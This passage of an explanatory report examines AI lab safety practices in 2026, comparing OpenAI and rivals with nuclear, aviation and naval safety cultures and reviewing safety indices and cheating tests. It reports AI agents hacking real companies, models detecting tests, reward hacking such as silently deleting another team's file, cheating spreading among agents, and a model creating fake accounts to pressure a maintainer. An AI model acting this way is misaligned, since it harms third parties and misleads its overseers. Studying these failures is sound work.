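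There is no good measurement of whether this has happened. The letter reports what three former employees heard from colleagues in the week after their dismissal, when feelings were strongest. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July petition on slowing automated AI development. Those employees were willing to take a public position, but they signed before the dismissals, and signing with hundreds of others is much safer than telling your own manager that a test should stop. Departures don't settle the question either, since people such as David Robinson, who also resigned from OpenAI in 2026, may have had other reasons for leaving.

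In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They also asked the company to keep its pause on work with its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They set a deadline of 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer.

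### Outside auditors and Paul Christiano

The researchers' most concrete fear was that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. Auditors' access was already in dispute. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures, and that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was even less auditable than earlier ones. Three days later Altman publicly promised independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees.

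So far the fear has not come true. METR was one of the four organisations that began working inside OpenAI in November, about a month after the letter. Work on monitoring also continued. At the end of October OpenAI said that, in a replay of the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors had raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. Auditors need more than access, however. METR's staff can read transcripts at OpenAI's offices, but they also rely on employees willing to tell them which ones to read.

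OpenAI had also strengthened its oversight shortly before the dismissals. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported on 9 September that Paul Christiano was joining the boards of both the company and its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, specified in its announcement that Christiano became a member of its board and its Safety and Security Committee, but is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

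Christiano is a serious choice, and a company that wanted only agreement on safety would probably have picked someone else. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human preferences. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He remains an adviser there but has stepped back from all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. The Foundation described him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

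The committee he joined oversees safety and security across OpenAI. Altman sat on it when OpenAI created it in May 2024 but left that September, when Zico Kolter became its chair. The committee is outside the research organisation, so it has some of the independence that the safety teams lost in the merger. But a board committee can't replace the people who run the tests. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has hired enough people to make up for the staff it lost, because it has not given a safety headcount.

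Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to this committee, among others. The committee could ask to see the investigation's findings in confidence and then say publicly whether those findings supported the dismissals. OpenAI's remaining staff would learn more from that than they have from either side's statements, and the company would not have to publish anyone's private messages.

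## October 2026: the argument that safety research is not the same as safe operation

On 3 October 2026, two days after news of the three dismissals, *The Atlantic* published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". But he thought the company was too busy rushing from one launch to the next to take the care its work needed.

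### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, which it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable. When OpenAI's product only wrote text, most failures affected the person reading it, but agents that can break into computers can also harm people who never used the product, as Hugging Face found.

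OpenAI could get better at preventing failures and still do more harm overall. If the number of failures halves in a year but the average failure does three times as much damage, total damage rises by half.

Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants and busy airports. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (华尔街见闻), a Chinese account of his essay, reports that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or reactors from melting down.

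He did not think borrowed procedures would be enough. Before anyone built much stronger systems, he also wanted a new science that could establish whether models make safe choices when nobody is watching. Developing it would take difficult research. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he considered new rules and laws insufficient without a change of culture.

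Robinson was well placed to judge how OpenAI prepares a launch, and he criticized the company under his own name. His remark about colleagues is weaker evidence, since a company with thousands of employees may have former reactor operators he never met. He also disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, which shows he expected opposition but doesn't affect whether he is right.

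His most telling example happened after OpenAI had tightened its safeguards following the Hugging Face breach. According to 华尔街见闻, a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but training continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. If the account is accurate, the researchers had built a working detector, but the company had not made sure that an alarm would stop the run.

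### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". The spokesperson told Reuters that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. OpenAI told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

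OpenAI could point to some recent decisions. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's safety tests. It had also notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International.

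These decisions required sacrifices that a company concerned only with speed would not have made. But OpenAI was saying that it slows down when it sees danger, which only partly addresses Robinson's worry about failures that happen before anyone sees the danger, or before anyone acts on it.

### Three Mile Island, Challenger and the aircraft carriers

Sociologists and political scientists debated such failures decades before frontier labs existed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow claimed that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He identified these technologies by two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators did not plan and cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene.

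Perrow's main case was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 1979 its pumps stopped supplying the water that carried heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. Misled by this and another instrument, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Nobody had foreseen this combination of ordinary faults.

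OpenAI's July tests were complex in this sense, because nobody had planned for hundreds of agents to work together. But the tests were less tightly coupled than a reactor, which keeps producing heat after shutdown. A lab can stop a test at any time and lose little more than time and the money it spent on computing, unless its agents are already inside somebody else's systems.

Perrow is an awkward ally for Robinson, because on his view the nuclear industry is a poor model for anyone. He thought society should abandon nuclear power altogether, and he warned that backup systems add complexity and can cause accidents of their own.

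The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, a disaster whose danger experts had warned of. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber O-ring seals in one of its boosters had failed. The evening before, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred separately and reversed it over their engineers' continued objections.

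In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the seals in the joints at all, but it did as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers and managers studied the damage, decided that the seals still had a safety margin and kept flying. They did the same as more damage appeared, and each safe return made the next exception easier to accept. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

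OpenAI may have gone through something similar with its testing windows. If a company tests a model for a week and nothing terrible happens, a week looks long enough the next time. Without records of earlier alerts, no one can tell whether its on-call staff had also grown used to strange ones by June 2026.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to have fewer accidents than Perrow would predict. They looked at air traffic control, electricity supply and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, and called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, young and often inexperienced crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck, yet even the most junior sailor can halt flights if they see a danger.

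Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) describes a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His commanders redirected all airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended him at a formal ceremony.

La Porte and Paula Consolini explained in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) how authority shifts in such organisations. In quiet periods, people follow the formal hierarchy and fixed procedures. When the pace rises, whoever knows most about the problem takes charge, whatever their rank. La Porte and Consolini also pointed out that these organisations cannot rely on trial and error, because a single error might destroy them.

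The two schools never fully settled their dispute. Scott Sagan compared them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and found that Perrow's pessimism fitted the cases better. The Berkeley studies show that some organisations can run dangerous technology well for long periods. But the carriers they studied have large crews, constant training and, in peacetime, commanders who can put safety ahead of the schedule, so the studies are weaker evidence that a company in a hurry could do the same.

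### Finding a hazard and acting on it

Safety researchers find out what can go wrong and how likely it is. Running a dangerous operation safely takes other arrangements. Staff need fixed duties, so that everyone knows who must act on a warning, and someone on site needs the authority to stop the work. Staff also need to be able to report mistakes without being punished, and they need drills to prepare them for their first emergency.

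The Challenger launch is the clearest example of the difference. Thiokol's engineers understood the hazard better than anyone, but they could only advise against the launch, and it went ahead. Some later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. The OpenAI testers who disliked the April 2025 update to GPT-4o had much the same problem, because they had only their impressions to weigh against good test scores.

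More research might have helped in both cases. The Thiokol engineers had incomplete data on how cold affected the seals, and one of the damaged seals had come from a warm launch. Clear results from cold-weather tests would have made it much harder for managers to overrule them. But the engineers had only one evening to make their case, and a rule that any serious objection postpones a launch would have worked with the evidence they had.

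Aviation offers the best example of reporting without penalty. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood the approach instructions. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the American authorities set up a confidential reporting scheme run by NASA, which generally protects crews from penalties if they promptly report an unintentional violation. Like United's warning, what OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026 did not reach the people who needed it, in their case in July.

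OpenAI had started writing its own operating rules before Robinson's essay came out. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company said that structured safety documents should be required before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* summarises the operational side and reports that OpenAI was still putting it into practice.

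| Arrangement | Example from an older industry | OpenAI's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed duties | carrier crews with set roles on the flight deck | a senior leader answers for the safety case and for any incident response, and this counts in performance reviews |
| Authority to stop | any sailor can halt flights | each senior reviewer has a veto, and training pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time |
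| Reporting without penalty | the confidential scheme for US aviation | a member of another team must write a dissent looking for holes in the safety case |
| Drills | reactor crews rehearse emergencies on simulators | red teams repeatedly attack the test environment |

The automatic pause is the most valuable of these rules, because it would have dealt with the alarm that went unheeded for two and a half hours. The written dissent is also a good idea, but it protects a critic the company has appointed. An engineer who raises an unwelcome concern unasked is at greater risk, especially after the October dismissals.

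The vetoes belong to senior people, including the head of research or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw and judge independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. If they all rely on the same flawed test, that chance could be close to 30%. Since July, OpenAI's head of safety has reported to its vice president of research and safety, so these two reviewers may not judge very independently.

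### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

Nuclear engineers can calculate how hot a core will get without cooling and list most of the ways a pump can fail, but nobody can analyse a frontier model's possible failures in this way. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describing modern AI as "grown more than designed". The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that each level of ability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

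Rigid procedures may therefore guard against the wrong threat. On 5 July OpenAI's security staff did most of what a good manual would prescribe for an ordinary break-in, but the danger came from the models' own tendencies. A longer checklist of the same kind would not have helped much.

Tests are also less reliable for AI than inspections are for aircraft, because a model, unlike a wing, can behave differently when it knows it is being checked. According to 华尔街见闻, Apollo Research concluded that good behaviour by GPT-6 Astra could neither prove nor disprove that it was aligned, because the model so often recognised tests and the testers had so little time. A lab that required a good score before every launch could therefore follow its rule and still learn little about whether its models were aligned.

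Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also does research at OpenAI, wrote that AI had gone in a few years from something like the Wright brothers to carrying billions of people. Aviation learned its safety lessons through deadly accidents, but it had decades to learn them, and AI doesn't. This supports Robinson's view of the danger but makes his remedy look harder to apply, because carrier crews became good at their work by repeating it thousands of times, whereas an AI lab may replace its most capable system several times a year.

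These objections count most against copying specific rules. Authority to stop, quick reporting and a habit of investigating small oddities don't depend on knowing the hazard in advance. The seaman's commanders stopped because they couldn't rule out that his tool would wreck an engine. OpenAI could have applied the same standard to the alert of 27 June without any theory of why its agents were talking to each other.

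### The case for iterative deployment, and its limits

OpenAI has a considered argument for learning from use. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes a company statement that OpenAI once thought of AGI as a single moment when AI would suddenly become world-changing. On that view, a lab could only practice for that moment, so OpenAI held back GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, for fear of misuse. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If that is right, it argued, a lab can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

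The best thing about iterative deployment is that it keeps the increase in capability between releases small. If a lab developed four generations of a model in secret and released only the last, the public, the lab's own responders and its regulators would face their first serious failure with a far more powerful system than if they had dealt with the earlier three. Public use also exposes faults that tests miss. "roon", a widely followed commentator on X, called iterative deployment a huge success in reply to Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy research lead.

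Much depends on whether a failure can be undone. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, though not whatever it had already done to vulnerable users. It could not withdraw instructions for a biological weapon once somebody had copied them. Suppose that each launch carries a 1% risk of an irreversible disaster. Over 12 launches, the number Robinson worked on, the chance of at least one is

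1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

Eleven launches without a disaster would look like a strong record, but would be quite likely even at this level of risk. The lab would also learn little from them about how to prevent a disaster on the twelfth. Robinson's essay cites Paul Christiano, who had warned on joining the OpenAI Foundation's board that rapidly improving AI could very soon lead to an irreversible loss of control.

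The policy also depends on somebody noticing the failure. Users complained loudly about crude flattery, but a model that misbehaves only when it detects no monitoring may prompt no complaints. The Hugging Face breach happened before any deployment, and releasing products gradually does not protect against accidents inside the lab. According to Kahn, OpenAI's research organisation was by August using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work.

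Former OpenAI staff tended to think the policy had once been reasonable. Brundage wrote that it might have made sense in the days of GPT-3. Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team, agreed with Robinson's central criticism and said practices that had worked a year earlier no longer prevented serious accidents. Iterative deployment still seems sensible for faults that a lab can detect and reverse, such as a bad tone or a wrong refusal. For dangerous hacking, dangerous biology and agents that might escape, a lab needs good evidence of safety before it starts the run, even if gathering it delays the run by months.

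### What one lab cannot do alone

Those months are expensive when rivals don't wait too. Take two labs that can each work carefully or fast, and score the outcomes for one of them from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| This lab's choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 |
| Fast | 4 | 2 |

This lab scores one point more by going fast, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both go fast and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by being careful. This can happen even when both labs are well informed and well organised. Researchers can describe the danger correctly and their warning can reach the right executive, who then decides that a delay would only give the lead to someone less careful.

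An outside rule can change the result. If inspectors always catch a lab going fast, and it loses two points each time, being careful becomes the better choice in both columns. If they catch it less than half the time, the expected penalty is under one point and going fast is still the better choice.

People inside the labs made much the same argument in 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July petition, and in September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted the labs' own frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors and governments enforcing them. Also in September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman backed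 the plan.

Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 29 November in a post titled "People must remain in control of the future". They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each lab would have to show that its safeguards work before it passes the next limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that they argued a lab holding back alone can fall behind competitors, and that OpenAI's own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The proposal doesn't set exact thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) notes that it also doesn't settle who would check that a lab can spot risky behaviour while a system is running. Without such checks, the labs would again have to trust one another.

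These statements are good evidence of what insiders believe, partly because some of them are inconvenient for the people making them. They are also useful to a leading lab, since a shared limit would hold back rivals trying to catch up. Pachocki also wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defensive systems, an argument Kahn called circular. Willison (2026) quotes Pachocki's qualification that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

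Competition explains less than the labs sometimes suggest. NASA had no rival about to launch a shuttle in January 1986, and the pressure to launch came from its own schedule and budget. Altman said in September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). A lab can let an on-call engineer stop a suspicious test without its rivals' cooperation, though it probably needs that cooperation to hold back its best model for a year.

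## How labs with large and small safety teams compare by late 2026

If research depth makes a lab safer, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should behave better than developers with fewer safety researchers, such as xAI, Meta and Moonshot. By December 2026 the three had mostly done better in grades from outside experts and in independent tests of their models. But the evidence is weaker than the rankings suggest, because experts can grade only what they can find out about a company, and models from the same lab behaved very differently in the tests.

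### The AI Safety Index

Seven experts graded nine companies in six domains for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute gave them evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

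The table gives the overall results and those for three of the six domains. An A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0. Existential Safety covers companies' plans for keeping control of much more capable AI.

| Company | Overall | Information Sharing | Current Harms | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | C | D |
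| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | C- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | F |

The three labs best known for safety research took the top three places, well ahead of Meta. But a company can raise many of these grades by publishing more. Information sharing, safety frameworks and governance cover 18 of the 37 indicators. The institute's first recommendation to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral was to publish a full safety framework.

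Even the grades for testing depend on disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the previous edition's notes on one indicator, records that Anthropic ran its final tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released. A lab that did the same and told nobody would probably have got no credit. The grades are therefore better evidence of what a company has written down than of what its staff do under pressure. Grading on disclosure still makes some sense, since outsiders can't catch a company breaking a rule they have never seen.

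The leaders have a smaller advantage in Current Harms, the domain that comes closest to measuring how products behave. Google DeepMind received a C there, only one step above the C- that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received, although its overall score is more than twice theirs.

OpenAI came first for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with many outside testers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the index's results on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The experts couldn't have known about the first warning in May because OpenAI had not yet disclosed it. The institute had at least identified the right weakness, since it advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before giving staff broad access to a model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in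 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores don't certify that a company's models are safe in use.

The institute isn't neutral either, since it campaigns for stricter control of AI, and it keeps the experts' individual grades confidential. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Even Anthropic, which received the best grade, had done so in the third version of its safety framework.

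### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured only how open companies are. Its researchers, from Stanford and several other American universities, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell to 40 out of 100, with IBM first and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney last (aicatnews, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Part of the drop may have come from the researchers making several indicators harder to satisfy (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

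IBM's first place shows that the most transparent company need not have the deepest research. It isn't among the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, and few people would name it before Google DeepMind as a centre of research on severe AI risks. A company that sells modest models to cautious businesses may have more to gain from openness and fewer secrets to protect.

The scores also depend partly on which companies took part. OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted reports on their own models, while the index's team prepared the reports for Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The models were OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3, all long outdated by December 2026. The 2025 edition is still the latest, and its findings on xAI are consistent with the AI Safety Index.

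### Gray Swan's tests of cheating

Tests of what models do depend much less on this paperwork. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. One test measures how often AI agents reward hack, or cheat to complete an ordinary task. Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios, calculates the share of runs in each scenario in which the model cheated, and averages the 25 results.

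*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios. Gray Swan asked an agent to free space in a shared store of software files. The agent freed the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
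| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, among others | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

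OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The small differences near the top may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%.

Google's results are the best test of whether customers can judge a model by the lab that made it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Google DeepMind ranks third among the big labs, behind OpenAI and Anthropic, if judged by Neon, but last, behind xAI, if judged by Flash. Both models came from a company with one of the largest safety groups in the world. At Anthropic, Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

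Cybersecurity tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in 2026 on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest a reason. All five models tried to cheat, and the institute concluded that the rate of cheating depended heavily on how the developer had trained each model, not just on how capable it was, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A lab's researchers may know how to discourage cheating, but that helps customers only if the lab applied the method to the model they use.

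Gray Swan has a conflict of interest. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, whose model came first. Datadog's speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*, lists both roles. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on such conflicts. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which is sensible but means outsiders can't check whether the scenarios happen to suit one lab's models.

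The ranking changes with the test, which is mildly reassuring about bias. Gray Swan also measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. Google's Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%) did best, with Claude models close behind. The figure was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for an Nvidia model.

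### How far a low cheating score can be trusted

Gray Swan used ordinary tasks, and a model that is honest on those may cheat on harder ones. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks that offered tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Some models almost never took a shortcut on the standard tasks but did so more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that developers' training suppresses cheating only when a model can solve the task honestly. That fits the Hugging Face breach, where the agents mostly discussed impossible tasks.

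Agents may also behave worse in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A customer who runs hundreds of agents together therefore can't assume that a score of 0.8% will hold.

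A model can also learn to look good in tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has merely taught its models to game alignment tests. Private scenarios reduce this risk but don't remove it, since models can recognise tests. Anthropic adds, from its own audits of models, that if one model fails less often than another, the testers may just not have found the version of the test that would make it fail.

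Gray Swan tests models that people can already use. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that the risks also depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally, which most outside tests can't assess. No public ranking would have included the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

### xAI, Meta and Moonshot

xAI is the clearest case of a thin safety team going with poor results. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful one. It also found that xAI reported no tests of whether its models could speed up AI research, and had no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. xAI's score fell from 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to 0.65 the following summer. It did badly on transparency as well, and Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of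 Gray Swan's runs.

Meta is harder to classify. Its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 over the same period, moving it from sixth to fourth. It had published a more detailed safety framework and offered rewards to outsiders who report flaws related to catastrophic risks. But the institute criticised it for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging the company, and said this undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy. Meta is a good example of why a lab's safety documents and its conduct should be scored separately.

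Neither index includes Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, so most of the comparable evidence about it comes from Gray Swan's tests. Moonshot's models cheated more often than the leading ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and prompt injection worked far more often on Kimi K3.1 Pro than on Gemini 4 Argon. Anyone can download Kimi's weights, so a business may run the model without the extra filters that a lab can add on its own servers. This makes the behaviour that Moonshot trains into the model more important.

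Labs that do more safety research seem to have better-behaved models, at least among their latest ones. But this is weak evidence, because with only four labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI), the one with the smallest safety team would come last a quarter of the time by chance. The comparison also favours Google DeepMind because it leaves out Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Even if the pattern is real, the research may not have caused the better behaviour. A rich lab can hire more safety researchers, but it can also pay for more testing, security staff and retraining. It has commercial reasons to do so, because customers don't want an agent that deletes other people's files. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra after promising more training against reward hacking in response to the breach, so some of the model's excellent score may come from what the company learned from its worst lapse.

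### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic, the lab with the best grade, had failures of the same kind as OpenAI's. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from both labs attacked "real people and organizations" in July 2026, during cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

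The government institute and Anthropic share responsibility for that incident. The institute failed to contain the model, because it ran the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. But Anthropic had trained the model, and a better-aligned one wouldn't have deceived a stranger even when it was able to.

Anthropic has less of an excuse for the cases it disclosed on 30 July. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites them as three real-world incidents in Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #79* that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI had hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

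Meta's models had also hacked real systems during tests, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* gave no details, so the severity of Meta's case can't be compared with that of the others. Still, it is hard to blame these break-ins on something peculiar to OpenAI's management, because at least three companies had given capable models hacking tasks in environments that failed to contain them.

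### Why a count of lapses can mislead

Most of the known incidents of this kind involve labs that do a lot of safety research, but that doesn't show that the research makes things worse. One reason is that a lab that lets in more outside testers gives them more chances to find a fault. The UK institute's cybersecurity tests, for example, covered models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they couldn't have revealed anything about xAI or Moonshot.

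The number of releases matters as well. Take two imaginary labs. Over two years, Lab A releases 60 models and updates, and the public learns of six lapses. Lab B releases 12 and the public learns of three. Newspapers would have written about twice as many lapses at Lab A, although its rate per release is much lower. If Lab A is also more open, the true gap is wider still:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
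| Releases | 60 | 12 |
| Lapses the public knows about | 6 | 3 |
| Known lapses per release | 10% | 25% |
| Share of all lapses that become public | 75% | 50% |
| All lapses | 8 | 6 |
| All lapses per release | about 13% | 50% |

The result depends on the fourth row, the share of lapses that become public, which nobody outside a real lab knows. If the public heard of only 30% of Lab A's lapses and all of Lab B's, Lab A would have had 20 lapses, or one for every three releases. Lab B would be safer, with one for every four. OpenAI's record shows that lapses can stay hidden for a long time. Moody (2026) wrote that the company seemed to have known about its agents' attack on the German wiki for many months before the public did.

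Public reporting isn't yet good enough to fill the gap. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found uneven progress among 13 developers and warned that companies increasingly share information in private. The report reviewed four practices, including the reporting of incidents and policy violations, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

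Users' reports don't depend on the companies, but they have a different bias. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, which it labels as unverified. An AI classifier rated 121 of them severe. The published reports come from sites like GitHub and Hacker News, where programmers talk, so a popular coding agent will attract far more of them than an obscure one that fails more often.

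A lapse at a lab with hundreds of millions of users can also hurt more people than the same lapse at a lab with fewer users, so a low rate of lapses per release doesn't make them harmless. And stronger models make new kinds of failure possible. A lab whose agents can't break into a company like Hugging Face will have no such breach to report, however carelessly it runs its tests.
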